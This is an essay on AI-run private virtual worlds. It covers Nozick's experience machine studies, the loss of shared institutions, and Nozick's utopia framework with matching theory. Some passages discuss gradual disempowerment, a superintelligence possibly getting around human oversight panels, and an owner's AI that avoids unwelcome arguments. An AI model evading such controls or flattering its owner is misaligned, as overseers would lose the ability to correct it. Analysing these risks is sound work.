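Other people can also make life worse. Deneulin and Townsend mention racism and unhappy marriages as problems between people, not just within one person. Private worlds would end bullying, since it requires at least two people. Someone whom others have always treated badly might reasonably think that escaping this was worth giving up parties.

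### Would it matter if Ann never found out?

A private world could supply every experience in the table. If a life is only as good as it feels to the person living it, Ann loses nothing when her AI replaces Cleo with a perfect imitation and never tells her.

In 1974, Robert Nozick devised a thought experiment to test whether we care only about how our lives feel. The Niskanen Center's *choosing the experience machine* quotes his description, in which neuropsychologists could make you think and feel that you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. Nozick asked whether you would plug in for life, with your experiences programmed in advance. He expected people to refuse, and concluded that we care about more than how our lives feel.

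The biological version of Yampolskiy's proposal comes close to this, except that the owner would make real choices instead of following a program. People in Nozick's machine do nothing, believe things that are false, and are alone, so if somebody refuses to plug in, we can't tell which of these put them off.

Most people refuse the experience machine when they read Nozick's story. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave the story to first-year philosophy and marketing students, and 66 of 79 (84%) chose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 71% did so in a 2018 study by Hindriks and Douven, who used a shorter version.

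The philosopher Felipe De Brigard suspected that people don't want to give up the life they have. In 2010 he published a study that reversed the story. As The Chronicle of Higher Education retells it, a man in a black jacket and sunglasses comes to your door on a Saturday morning. He apologises, explains that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you want him to unplug you.

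De Brigard tested three versions, each on 24 students. In one, students who left the machine would wake up in a maximum-security prison, and only 3 of the 24 chose to leave. In another, each student was really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. The third said nothing about the life outside. In a further version, which said only that life outside was not at all like the life they knew, 59% chose to stay in the machine.

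The prison result doesn't show much, because somebody can value reality and still value freedom more. The 59% is more interesting, because if people turned down Nozick's machine purely because they value reality, most of them should have wanted to leave this one. De Brigard attributes the result to status quo bias, an unjustified preference for things to stay as they are. Weijers, in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, also argued that this bias best explains why people refuse the machine.

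The samples were small, but Basil Smith found something similar in 2011 with a more varied group from two countries. His version put more emphasis on having to start life again, and 71% stayed.

### How much does status quo bias explain?

Weijers tried to measure the bias by changing Nozick's story one step at a time. Removing distracting details lowered the share of students who chose reality by 16 percentage points. Asking what a stranger should do, instead of what the students should do, lowered it by another 12. Weijers then rewrote the stranger's situation to neutralise the status quo, which lowered the share by 12 more, so it dropped from 84% to about 44% in total.

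The last two steps both make the reader's present life less relevant, and together they account for 24 points. Weijers later very tentatively estimated the effect of status quo bias at 25%. This bias seems real and fairly large, but more than two-fifths of the students still preferred reality for the stranger after Weijers had done his best to remove the bias.

In an earlier version of the experiment, in 2011, students read that people in the machine still made their own decisions, while in the later version they read that it only felt that way. With the status quo neutralised, 75 of 124 students (60%) favoured the machine in 2011, compared with about 56% later. Real choices, which private worlds would also offer, therefore seem to have made little difference.

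Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, reports that defenders of hedonism, the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter to well-being, have used results like these against Nozick. The results show that we can't assume a preference for reality is widespread, but not that it is rare. A private world that suited half of humanity would still be unsuitable for the other half.

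People might choose to stay in De Brigard's machine more out of loyalty than inertia, since leaving would mean losing everyone they know. Smith made this criticism, and Weijers accepted that such loyalty could have made the bias look larger than it is. This explanation also gives some support to private worlds. In the Chronicle's version of the story, everyone you have ever known was part of a program, yet many students would apparently rather keep those companions than start again among real strangers.

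### When your friends have gone too

A further study in *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) tested the role of relationships directly. It asked 140 American adults, recruited online, to imagine being offered a permanent place in a machine that serves only one person. They would meet no real people there, only improved versions of their favourite people and some amazing new ones, and wouldn't know they were in a machine. Participants had to ignore the effects on everyone else and say what would be best for themselves. 42% said they should accept.

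Another 101 people read the same story, with the addition that all their family and friends had already moved into machines of their own and that there would be no more contact with them in reality or in the machines. This time 68% said they should accept.

This is nearly a survey about private worlds. Both groups would lose the same amount of contact with reality by accepting, but the second had much less company to give up. The share who would stay out was 58% in the first group and 32% in the second, which suggests that many people would stay in reality in large part because of the people they know there. It also suggests that private worlds could become more tempting as more people move into them, because those still outside would have fewer friends left.

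The addition to the story may also have made the offer seem safer, though, since everybody you trust has accepted it. And 32% would still stay out even if everyone close to them had gone in. Some of them may value reality for itself, while others may want to meet new people or may not trust the machine.

In both surveys, people who called their relationships supportive and rewarding were more likely to accept the machine, once Weijers accounted for their other answers. This doesn't fit a simple explanation based on relationships. Perhaps these people expected the machine to copy their relationships well. Weijers cautions that the analysis had not yet been corrected for the large number of traits it tested, so the result could easily be due to chance.

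An AI that followed Ann's extrapolated volition would have to treat these motives differently. Preferring something just because it is familiar looks like a mistake that she might drop on reflection. Her wish for the real Cleo doesn't depend on any mistake, so she would probably still have it if she were better informed.

### Virtual things can be real

De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds that people may refuse Nozick's machine because they dislike risk, and points out that users of Second Life find meaning and fulfilment in a virtual world. Their experience is good evidence that a worthwhile life needn't involve much of the physical world, though these users have one another for company.

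The philosopher David Chalmers goes further and rejects the contrast between virtual and real. In his 2017 paper "The Virtual and the Real", he argued that virtual objects really exist as digital objects, made of computer processes, and can affect one another and us. A virtual tree is neither wooden nor a hallucination, and somebody who plants one has really done something.

If Chalmers is right, Ann's simulated forest could give her much of what she wants from a forest. She could explore it, change it and discover things in it that she hadn't imagined. She might still miss having one made of wood, but her world wouldn't be an illusion just because a computer runs it.

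Chalmers's argument works even better for virtual worlds with several people in them. When Ann and Cleo talk through avatars, their conversation is real, and so is any quarrel they have. If Cleo is only a character that experiences nothing, his view implies that the character is a real digital object, but not that it is Ann's friend or is glad to see her.

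## What happens to shared institutions?

Ann chose Cleo as a friend, but she doesn't choose the judge who hears her case or the farmers who grow her coffee. Institutions, which are lasting sets of rules and roles such as courts, markets and parliaments, mostly connect people with strangers whose company few of us would miss. We value a court mainly because it settles disputes, so we could perhaps do without it if there were no disputes or if an AI settled them better.

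Shared institutions settle conflicts, pool knowledge scattered among many people, correct mistakes through criticism, hold powerful people to account, and help people form and revise their values. Separation would make some of this work unnecessary, and AI could take over some of the rest.

### A court with fewer cases

Suppose Bob's cows get into Ann's garden and eat her lettuces. A court can decide whether Bob owes her compensation. If Ann and Bob live in separate worlds, the cows can't reach the lettuces, so the case never arises. The same is true of most disputes about noise, fences, car crashes and burglary.

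The remaining cases would be harder. Owners would still trade computing power and break their agreements. Some couples who shared a universe would separate, and although both partners could keep a copy of the house, they probably wouldn't want to copy their daughter. Someone would also have to decide whether OldSteve, the mind designed to consent to its own suffering, is a victim of torture.

An AI could decide such cases quickly, and perhaps more consistently than human judges do. But a court also lets the losing side find out why it lost and challenge the reasons. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, give three reasons why this is difficult when an AI makes the decision:

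- Lawyers can cross-examine a human official, but nobody can yet confirm that the reasoning a model displays is the reasoning that produced its answer.
- A caseworker handles hundreds of cases and an AI system can handle millions, too many for people to review one by one.
- Trade secrets and contracts may prevent anyone from inspecting the model.

Better research could remove the first obstacle, and the designers of a base layer could avoid the third by making its software public, but the second would remain. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest safeguards that get stricter as the AI does more. If a court moved from letting AI draft research memos to letting it recommend bail or sentences, the court would have to tell the people affected, keep full records, have a human approve each decision, and allow appeals. Human approval would be hard to arrange if everyone lived in a private world,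 so some owners would have to leave theirs from time to time to serve as judges.

### Coffee, science and second opinions

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) uses coffee to illustrate how much a market coordinates. Farmers, agricultural scientists, shippers and baristas all help to produce a cup, mostly out of self-interest, and the drinker doesn't have to know any of them. Ann's AI would already have learned how she likes her coffee and could simulate it, so her world would need no supply chain. Owners would still need something like a market to trade computing power, but an auction could serve that purpose. Little is therefore lost through separation in this case.

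Science also pools knowledge, and AI could probably make most discoveries without human help. The way scientists catch one another's mistakes is harder to replace.

Suppose the software that runs every private world mistakes numb resignation for contentment in one owner out of a thousand. Ann is one of these owners. She feels low, but her AI reports that she is doing well, so she concludes that the trouble must be with her. Among a million owners, a thousand would have the same experience, but each would know only of their own. If they could compare their cases, somebody would soon notice the fault, much as doctors discover a drug's rare side effects by collecting reports from many patients.

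The AIs could share information on behalf of their owners, which would reveal many faults, but not this one, because every affected AI would report that its owner was content. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that safety-critical fields stay safe by preserving ways to report, contest and recover from mistakes, rather than by eliminating mistakes. Private worlds could easily lose these safeguards.

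Extra opinions also help only if people make different mistakes. Condorcet, who described the circular vote, also worked out the arithmetic behind this. Suppose eleven people each have a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 92% of the time. If all eleven repeat what the same AI told them, the majority is right only 70% of the time. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues worry that people who rely on a few similar models will lose the benefit of independent judgement. They recommend that public bodies run several different models and compare the answers. The designers of private worlds could do the same, but they would have to maintain several kinds of software.

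### Changing one's mind

It is harder to tell when someone's values need correcting, because people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Opponents of slavery, including some who had escaped it, argued against it in public, and in many places governments eventually forced slave-owners to give it up. Slave-owners rarely gave it up because they had thought it over in private.

Ann's AI could argue with her too, perhaps better than any newspaper or preacher, but an AI that served only her would have a reason to drop the subject if she found its arguments tiresome. Schools, newspapers and parliaments expose people to critics they didn't choose and can't switch off. Without such critics, an owner's values might harden. Researchers have also studied this danger in simulations of people and AI systems learning from each other.

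Kulveit and colleagues describe another limit on bad ideas. Beliefs that badly damage a community tend to disappear when that community loses out to others. This correction is harsh, and nobody should miss the suffering it involves, but a private world would remove the correction without necessarily replacing it. If Bob came to believe that planning ahead is sinful, his AI would keep him fed and he would never find out what was wrong with the idea.

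So AI could do a lot of this work, but only if its designers let it tell owners things they don't want to hear. This again raises the question of how far an AI may influence its owner.

### Voting on the base layer

Most of what voters argue about today would become a private matter. Ann could have free museums and Bob could have none. People would still vote, but only on the base layer's rules.

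An AI that knew its owner's values could vote on her behalf. It would read every proposal and always vote, so the results might reflect what owners want better than today's elections do. But an election also has to be able to remove the people in charge. A government that loses usually leaves, partly because soldiers, officials and taxpayers might otherwise stop obeying it. Owners would not hold any of these roles, so they could not threaten to stop obeying in the same way.

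Owners might not know what to vote about. In the Scientific American opinion piece *AI Will Turn Our Lives into The Truman Show*, the biologists Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu warn that if personalised AI feeds everyone different information, people will share too little understanding of the world to make good decisions together. This goes rather far as a forecast about chatbots, but it would be literally true of owners who had forgotten that other worlds exist.

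### What if nobody needs the owners?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they need people's participation. Voters and shoppers deliberately influence governments and companies. But states also rely on citizens to work, pay taxes and fight, which has given rulers reasons to educate them and extend their rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse orders.

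Rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes, depend less on their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. The same could happen in other states if AI did most of the work, generated most of the tax revenue and staffed the army. Kulveit and colleagues call this process gradual disempowerment. It could happen without AI systems rebelling, because companies and countries that kept humans in charge could lose to competitors that didn't.

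Private worlds would be an extreme case of this. Their owners would do no work for the base layer, pay it no taxes and guard none of its machines, so even if they all went on strike, whoever runs it would lose nothing and would use less electricity.

Suppose ten billion owners have equal shares of computing power, and the people in charge quietly take 1% from each. That is enough for a hundred million more worlds. Every owner's forest becomes slightly less detailed. Few would notice, and those who did couldn't find out whether others had too.

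*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses the sociologist Michael Mann's division of power into economic, ideological, military and political kinds. People who lost one kind have often been able to push back with another, for instance by striking against a government that ignored their votes. AI may weaken all four at once. Owners would give up most of their power of all four kinds on the day they moved in.

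In one of the worst futures that Kulveit and colleagues imagine, necessities become unaffordable, but engaging virtual worlds full of AI characters are cheap. They compare the humans in such a future to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. Someone who owns a well-aligned AI would be far better off than those humans but would have about as little power over the people in charge.

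The argument relies heavily on rentier states, but being needed isn't the only thing that protects people. Norway grew rich on oil and stayed a democracy. Most wealthy countries also support old people who no longer work, largely because voters care about them and expect to be old one day. These examples suggest that good institutions can outlast the conditions that created them, but they offer less reassurance about a society whose voters have all stopped taking part in politics.

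### Would somebody stop it?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic's reply, accepts that power could become concentrated but doubts that everyone would lose it. A few dozen people control the leading countries and AI companies. If their AI systems were aligned, those systems could truthfully warn them that they were heading for catastrophe. The reply questions why they would then keep competing until they lost control themselves.

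Kulveit and colleagues would answer that whoever slows down first loses out to competitors, so even leaders who see the danger may not be able to stop. The critic seems right that good advice would make a complete loss of human control less likely. But this doesn't help Ann much, because she loses power even if humanity keeps it through a few dozen people who control the base layer.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that stories of gradual disempowerment include many feedback loops that make things worse and hardly any that make them better. In these stories, society slides towards disaster without serious opposition, although people have often organised against changes they feared. People can also act on what they expect before it happens, as when customers who believe a bank will fail rush to withdraw their money.

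This is a good objection to forecasts about our own world, but it is much weaker for private worlds. Opposition depends on people being able to find one another, share a complaint and refuse to do something that somebody needs, and separation would take away all three. Jedlička's point does suggest that people should settle the base layer's rules before moving in, when they would have the most influence because the builders would still need their consent.

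They could also keep some control afterwards. In the second paper, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe how Taiwan dealt with advertisements that impersonated public figures. In 2024 it brought together 447 randomly chosen citizens in 44 online rooms, and an AI system combined their proposals the same day. A law followed, and such advertisements fell by 94% within a year, though the law may not have caused all of the drop.

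If ten billion owners held a thousand panels of this size every year, each owner would have about a one in 22,000 chance of serving in a given year. That burden is small, but owners would have to remember that the base layer exists, and the panels would need some real power over it. For example, the machines might be built to stop making new allocations unless a panel renewed their authority. This would deliberately recreate the dependence that taxes and armies once created by accident, though a superintelligence running the base layer might find a way around it.

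### A million polite complaints

Even an accountable base layer could have trouble handling all the messages its owners send. Public offices have always relied on the effort it takes to write a letter or an appeal to limit how many they receive. After the 2020 American election, activists sent local offices so many requests for public records that Maricopa County had to move staff away from running elections.

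In both papers, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that AI removes this limit, since one person can now produce thousands of plausible submissions at almost no cost. The office can't cope with that many, even if none of them is false or harmful and the models that write them are safe and perfectly aligned with their users.

Suppose a million owners' AIs each send the base layer one well-argued complaint a day, and a human official needs ten minutes to read each complaint. Reading them all would take more than 20,000 officials working eight hours a day. An AI that noticed the queue might serve its owner best by sending two complaints a day, which would make the queue longer.

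Officials would also lose a rough guide to how much each complaint matters. People rarely spend a weekend writing about something they don't care about, but an AI can write eloquently about anything, so a complaint about the colour of a simulated sunset might read as well as Steve's complaint about OldSteve.

The base layer could use AI to sort the complaints. Suppose 1% of the million are serious, and the filter classifies 95% of each kind correctly. Each day it would pass on 9,500 serious complaints and 49,500 trivial ones, and wrongly reject 500 serious ones. A stricter filter would reject more serious complaints and a looser one would pass on more trivial ones, so somebody has to choose how strict to make it. Other designs might work better, such as having owners vote on one another's short statements instead of sending letters, which would make a flood of text less useful.

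The example matters for the reduction because every AI in it succeeds at its single-person task. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues more generally that alignment "does not compose", meaning that aligned systems need not behave well as a group. Großmann cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues in which teams of AI agents achieved business goals better than single agents did but scored worse on ethics. The models had been trained to follow the written principles that the AI company Anthropic uses for its Claude models. Großmann admits that such experiments don't show that the individual agents were perfectly aligned.

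*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes aligning AI systems and institutions together, because an AI can carry out an organisation's goals perfectly and still do harm if those goals conflict with what other people value. The paper recommends richer descriptions of values that distinguish lasting values from passing preferences and account for goods that people share. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues similarly hold that aligning AI and aligning institutions depend on each other, since somebody has to decide what AI should be aligned with and check that it is. On this view, the designers of private worlds have to do more than make each AI serve its owner, because the base layer is itself an institution and has to serve all the owners.

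### People who would gladly leave

Some people have good reasons to want to get away from institutions. In the 2010s, Australia's Robodebt scheme used average income to work out whether people on benefits owed the government money. Suppose a man earned $26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost his job and claimed benefits in the second half. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, his income is $1,000 a fortnight, so he appears to have been earning while he claimed. The government could then demand money he didn't owe. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) quotes a Royal Commission, which called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

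That man would have been better off in a private world, where no welfare office could pursue him. So would many others whom institutions coerce or shut out. A citizen of a dictatorship gives up no meaningful vote by leaving, and a member of a minority that loses every election gives up very little. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues acknowledge that even in democracies, organised and wealthy people have long had more say than others. Kulveit and colleagues point out that states have seized property and enforced discrimination, and that tobacco companies spent decades influencing both governments and public attitudes. Institutions like these can last a long time because the people who benefit from them also control how they change.

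A fair comparison between private worlds and shared institutions has to include institutions that fail. Robodebt was such a failure, and it took other institutions to correct it. People challenged it in court, and the Royal Commission established what had happened. If the base layer made a similar mistake and cut an owner's computing power, that owner would need somewhere to appeal, since nobody can move away from the base layer.

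### Suppose an AI governed perfectly

Most of these losses are instrumental, meaning they matter because things are more likely to go wrong without courts, critics and elections. We can test whether anything else is lost by imagining an AI that runs the base layer perfectly. It settles every dispute fairly, finds every mistake, and makes exactly the decisions the owners would have made after long discussion.

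In that case, hardly anyone would miss the market. Some victims of wrongdoing might still want other humans to hear them and publicly acknowledge the wrong. Some scientists might miss working on unsolved problems. These losses are real but seem small next to a perfect court and a cure for every disease.

Self-government is a stronger candidate. Many people in colonies wanted independence even when they expected it to bring hardship. This evidence is imperfect, since colonial rulers were flawed and people had many other reasons to want them gone. Still, we can easily imagine someone rejecting even a flawless foreign governor. A perfect AI could give Ann exactly the laws that she and the other owners would have made, but they wouldn't have made those laws themselves, just as she wouldn't have taken part in a conversation with Cleo if the AI had supplied her half.

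Ann's vote is one among ten billion and will almost certainly never decide anything, and she has complete control of her own world, which is more than any voter has ever had. But she may still lose something, because someone who values making decisions with others can value taking part without expecting to change the result, just as people join choirs that would be loud enough without them. Not everyone values taking part, and people who never vote or go to meetings might not feel that they had lost anything.

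Kulveit and colleagues think it would be an enormous loss if people could no longer direct the economy's resources towards human ends, even if nobody's living standards fell. Owners would keep part of this ability, because each would direct their own share, but they would no longer decide together what to do with the resources as a whole.

Giving owners a real vote on the base layer would preserve some self-government, but they would have much less to govern, because separation works by removing decisions from shared control. Ann, Bob and Cleo could still vote on how to divide the computing power, but there would be no valley for them to decide about together.

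## Can people keep shared worlds by choice?

The base layer could give each person the right to a private world, but also let people join any world whose members accept them and leave whenever they like. Yampolskiy allows owners to share a universe on these terms, and most people might choose to. Private worlds would then be a fallback if sharing failed. Ann, Bob and Cleo could share their valley again, but they would still disagree about what to do with it.

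### Nozick's imagined worlds

Robert Nozick, who devised the experience machine, described a similar arrangement in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He listed dozens of very different people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Buddha and the baseball player Yogi Berra, and thought no single kind of life could be best for all of them. He therefore proposed a framework in which people could form, join and leave communities of many kinds.

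To work out what such communities might be like, Nozick imagined that you could create any world, including its inhabitants, just by thinking of it. The inhabitants have the same power, so each can stay in your world or leave for one of their own. Nozick calls a world an "association" if all its inhabitants may leave, and an "east-berlin" if some may not. An association is stable if no member can imagine another association that they would rather live in and that they believe would be stable.

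Suppose Bob imagines a kingdom in which everyone else is his servant. The servants would be better off in the same kingdom without him, so they leave. Likewise, a stable association can't contain any group whose members would all do better by themselves. This is close to what game theorists call the core, the set of outcomes in which no group could make all its members better off by acting alone.

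Nozick also expected worlds to compete for members. Suppose Cleo plays the violin, and each of several villages would gain 12 units of value from having her. No village will give up more than 12, but if one offers her 5, another can offer 8, and the bidding continues until she gets about 12. People would therefore receive roughly what they contribute, unless everyone in a world accepts some other principle, such as equal shares.

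Cleo may gain a lot from village life, while the villagers may give up almost nothing by including her. For this reason, Nozick thought nobody would choose to be a "queen bee" among inferiors. He expected people to prefer living among equals with different talents. Kosoy, who pictured a personal utopia with a leading role, might disagree, and each could be right about their own preferences.

You could cheat in this model by imagining people whose strongest wish is to be slaves in your world, since they would never leave. Nozick forbids giving the inhabitants such a wish, either directly or through a past that you know will produce it. His rule would exclude the 1,000 townspeople whom Cleo's AI designed to want her as mayor.

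In *The framework for utopia*, Bader finds a similar gap for people who already exist. A ruler could make a community stable by brainwashing its unhappy members, or even by killing them, because the test depends only on what the remaining members want now. An AI that taught people to love whatever world they were in would also pass the test.

Nozick knew that real communities differ from imagined worlds. Moving is expensive, and people often don't know what other communities are like, sometimes because their own community hides this from them. Communities also interfere with one another, and nobody can create the neighbours they want. Thousand Nations' *Robert Nozick’s Framework For Utopia* (2009) points out that leaving a world and creating a new one cost nothing in the model.

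Simulated worlds would come much closer to this than countries do. Ann's AI could build her a new valley, tell her about every world that would accept her, and move her house and everything in it there. But it couldn't supply willing friends, and the worlds would still compete for computing power.

### Two archipelagos

Other writers have arrived at the same idea. Alexander (2014), in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism*, says he built a role-playing game around it without knowing about Nozick's version or one by the blogger Mencius Moldbug. Nozick saw the idea as the culmination of libertarian principles, Moldbug of conservative ones, and Alexander of liberal ones. The blog Survey & Range lists several more writers, including the political theorist Chandran Kukathas, and notes that the idea depends on a right to leave, which also complicates it greatly.

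In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), Kukathas pictures society as many islands in a sea of mutual toleration. An island may be illiberal as long as its people are free to leave, and Kukathas thinks people can be free to leave even if they would lose a great deal by leaving. He would not let the state impose one standard of schooling on all the islands, partly because he fears one large tyranny more than many small ones.

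Everyone on Alexander's islands pays taxes to a central government, UniGov. *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* describes UniGov's main task as making every society respect the right of exit, and warns that slavery and the oppression of minorities could follow without that right. UniGov also enforces strict laws on how people bring up children.

Nozick's central authority would stop communities from invading one another, settle their disputes and protect people's right to leave. Nozick didn't say what form this authority should take or how people should control it. In a system of private worlds, the base layer would do the authority's work.

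### How many people should share a world?

Larger groups offer more company but need more compromise. In an invented example, each member of a group of n people gains 12(1 − 1/n) from company and loses 0.5(n − 1) to compromise. The second person adds 6 to each member's gain, the third adds 2 and the fourth adds 1, while each adds 0.5 to the loss.

| People in the world | Value of company | Cost of compromise | Net value to each person |
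|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 9 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 9.6 | 2 | 7.6 |
| 6 | 10 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 10.8 | 4.5 | 6.3 |
| 25 | 11.52 | 12 | −0.48 |

The best group size is five. People in a group of 25 would be worse off than if they lived alone, but even a perfectly fitted private world is far worse for them than a group of five.

The best size depends on the numbers we choose. If AI halved what people lose by compromising, perhaps by letting each person see different weather, the best size would rise to seven. The formula suits a household better than a city, because people in a city share roads but don't have to agree on what to eat.

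Suppose eleven such people sort themselves freely. They form two groups of five, and the eleventh person lives alone. If one group let that person in, each of its five members would lose 0.1 and the newcomer would gain 7.5. Assuming a unit means the same to everyone, the total would rise from 76 to 83. But the members have no reason to agree unless they care about the newcomer. The arrangement that leaves this person alone is both stable and Pareto optimal.

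### Three people who never settle

Free sorting might also go on forever. Suppose Ann would rather live with Bob than with Cleo, Bob would rather live with Cleo than with Ann, and Cleo would rather live with Ann than with Bob. All three prefer living in any pair both to living alone and to living as a group of three. There are five ways to group them:

| Grouping | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Everyone alone | Any two of them would rather live together |
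| All three together | Any two of them would rather leave as a pair |
| Ann with Bob, Cleo alone | Bob leaves Ann for Cleo, who is glad of the company |
| Bob with Cleo, Ann alone | Cleo leaves Bob for Ann, who is glad of the company |
| Cleo with Ann, Bob alone | Ann leaves Cleo for Bob, who is glad of the company |

The last change brings Ann and Bob back together, and the circle starts again.

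Nozick admitted that his conditions didn't guarantee a stable world and that game theorists had only partly solved such problems. He gave a different example, in which a community of n people produces n² units of value and divides them equally. Ten people get 10 units each and twenty get 20, so everyone keeps leaving for a bigger community.

Stable groupings do exist under some conditions. In 1962, David Gale and Lloyd Shapley proved that one always exists when people belong to two sides, such as guests and hosts, and each person wants at most one partner from the other side. Each guest first asks their favourite host. Each host provisionally keeps the guest they like most among those who ask and turns away the others, who then ask their next choice. This continues until every guest has a place or has run out of acceptable hosts. If a guest would still prefer another host, that host has already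 turned them away for someone the host likes more, so no guest and host would both rather be paired with each other.

Gale and Shapley also showed that people who choose roommates from a single pool may have no stable arrangement. In 2001, Suryapratim Banerjee, Hideo Konishi and Tayfun Sönmez found a condition that guarantees one for groups of any size. Any set of people must contain a group whose members all like it at least as much as any other group they could form within that set. Once that group forms, none of its members has a reason to leave, and we can repeat the step with everyone else. The eleven people meet this condition because any five of them form an ideal group. Ann, Bob and Cleo don't meet it because no two of them are each other's first choice.

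Ann, Bob and Cleo would settle if the two people in each pair enjoyed living together equally. Ann and Bob would then have to enjoy it more than Ann and Cleo do, Bob and Cleo more than Ann and Bob, and Ann and Cleo more than Bob and Cleo. These three statements can't all be true. Friends often like each other about equally, so endless circles are probably uncommon.

The three could also take turns, with each pair sharing a world for a third of the time while the third person is alone. Or the burden of moving could keep the first pair together. If living with their first choice is worth 6 to each of them, living with their second choice is worth 5, and moving takes away 2, Bob has no reason to leave Ann. Cleo would then be alone just because the other two met first. Bader would not count this as a utopia, where people should stay in a community because they can't imagine anything better, not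 because leaving is too hard.

### When leaving is hard

Nozick observed that "If you don't like it here, don't join" is more convincing than telling people to leave, because someone who has spent years in a community has friends there and has helped to build it.

Suppose Ann has lived in a group of five for twenty years, and the other four vote to fill the valley with loud music. Her AI can copy the valley but not her friends. With the numbers above, she would fall from 7.6 to 0 if she left to live alone, so she will stay as long as the music takes away less than 7.6. The other four would each lose only 0.1 if she left, so her right to leave gives her very little influence over the music, though it does protect her from being miserable there. She would do better if another group had room for her, but a new group couldn't replace twenty years of friendship.

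Nozick's remedy is a contract. Before joining, Ann could insist that the others compensate her if they change the community in certain ways, and she could use the compensation to move. This seems reasonable for changes that people can foresee, and her AI could foresee many of them.

But contracts can also trap people. Nozick thought a free system would even allow someone to sell himself into slavery. He also recognised that a community may have claims on someone who leaves, for instance because it paid for their education in return for a promise to work there, or because it wants to punish them for a crime.

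Bader argues that if Ann promises to stay and then changes her mind, Nozick's theory of rights allows the others to hold her to the promise, but a world she wants to leave is no longer a utopia for her. A base layer that guaranteed exit could not enforce every promise, and people would have to agree on which ones it would not enforce.

### People nobody invites

If ten billion people formed groups of five, at most four would be left out because the numbers didn't divide evenly. A larger problem is that some people would be left out because others find them difficult, dull or frightening. They would at least have a comfortable private world, and they could form shared worlds with each other. But some of them would still have no friends, or would miss the people who had turned them away.

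In the earlier example, each member would lose so little by accepting the eleventh person that there is some case for having the base layer require it. But company is probably worth less than its value in the formula when people are ordered to provide it, and forcing people together could also cause much more harm than 0.1.

Bader considers the opposite case, in which a world can survive only if one person stays, but that person would rather live somewhere else. Forcing them to stay would leave that person worse off but give everyone else the world they like best. Deciding whether this is justified requires weighing that person's wishes against the others'. Bader points out that Nozick's framework treats everyone equally only when it can satisfy everyone completely. When it can't, we need another moral principle to determine how much each person's wishes should count.

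### Children

Children don't choose their first world. *Origins and Departures* (Hall, 2011) describes their position in liberal theory as paradoxical, because liberals value self-government but other people govern children for many years.

Nozick thought that children must somehow learn about other ways of living, but he saw that parents might not want their children to know about a community of great sexual freedom a hundred miles away. He left the problem unsolved. Natural Rights Libertarian's *Nozick’s Utopia and the Problem of Children* adds that parents in isolated communities might neglect their children's education so badly that the children couldn't manage anywhere else.

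Alexander would have UniGov representatives teach every child about the other communities, but admits this solution is imperfect. Mistreated children may believe that they deserve it, or that leaving would betray their family. Kukathas would leave much more to the communities, which avoids giving a central authority control over what every child learns but gives mistreated children less protection.

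Never hearing about other worlds seems a greater danger to children than poor schooling, because an AI tutor could help a young person who left their community without the right skills. The rule that children must hear about other worlds would have to apply everywhere, because the communities most eager to opt out would often be the ones whose children needed it most.

### Governing a shared world

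Choosing neighbours makes agreement easier, but each group still has to aggregate its members' preferences. If Ann, Bob and Cleo share a valley, their majority votes will again cycle between the forest, the farm and the town. They could each find neighbours who want the same landscape, but then they wouldn't be living with one another.

In Nozick's framework, a community may impose rules that a state may not. A kibbutz, for example, can make equal sharing a condition of membership. Its members still have to decide what equal sharing means and who checks it.

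Online communities show that people need government even when they can leave easily. *Cyber-Libertarian Exit* (2025) observes that once these communities pass a medium size, they all tend to develop a bureaucracy to moderate what people post.

Still, the right to leave makes aggregation less dangerous. If talks among Ann, Bob and Cleo break down, each can go to a comfortable private world. That is a far better disagreement point than having nothing, and no one has to accept a deal worse than living alone. They can disagree about how to divide the benefits of living together without risking everything they have.

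This protection covers only what happens in a person's own world. Bader argues that even an ideal framework is guaranteed to satisfy only people's preferences about their own community. Someone who wants the whole world to follow one way of life could build a community that follows it, but could not make anyone else join. People also could not each choose their own framework, so Nozick's minimal state would impose its ideals on anyone who wanted a different kind of state.

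### What comes back, and what doesn't

Most participatory goods would return, since people who want conversations or parties could have them with others who want the same. Ann could keep her friendship with Cleo, and if she published a novel, real readers would be free to dislike it. People who share a world could maintain a culture together. They could also govern themselves again, because they would have a shared valley to make decisions about.

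Shared worlds could also restore some of the ways institutions correct mistakes. Nozick doubted that anybody could design a perfect society, so he preferred what he called "filter devices", in which people try out many communities, leave or improve the bad ones, and copy the good ones. This works well when the people living with a mistake can recognise it. But if a world's members share a comforting false belief, they may be happy to stay, and the belief may attract newcomers.

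Bigger communities might need help getting started. Suppose a hundred people would each enjoy living in a town, but only if at least sixty others lived there too. If they all start in private worlds, nobody wants to move first. Bader describes this kind of coordination failure as one way people can get stuck in a stable situation that isn't a utopia. AIs could solve it by collecting promises to move that take effect only once enough people have made them. Similar promises could help keep an existing town together if people were leaving only because they expected everyone else to go.

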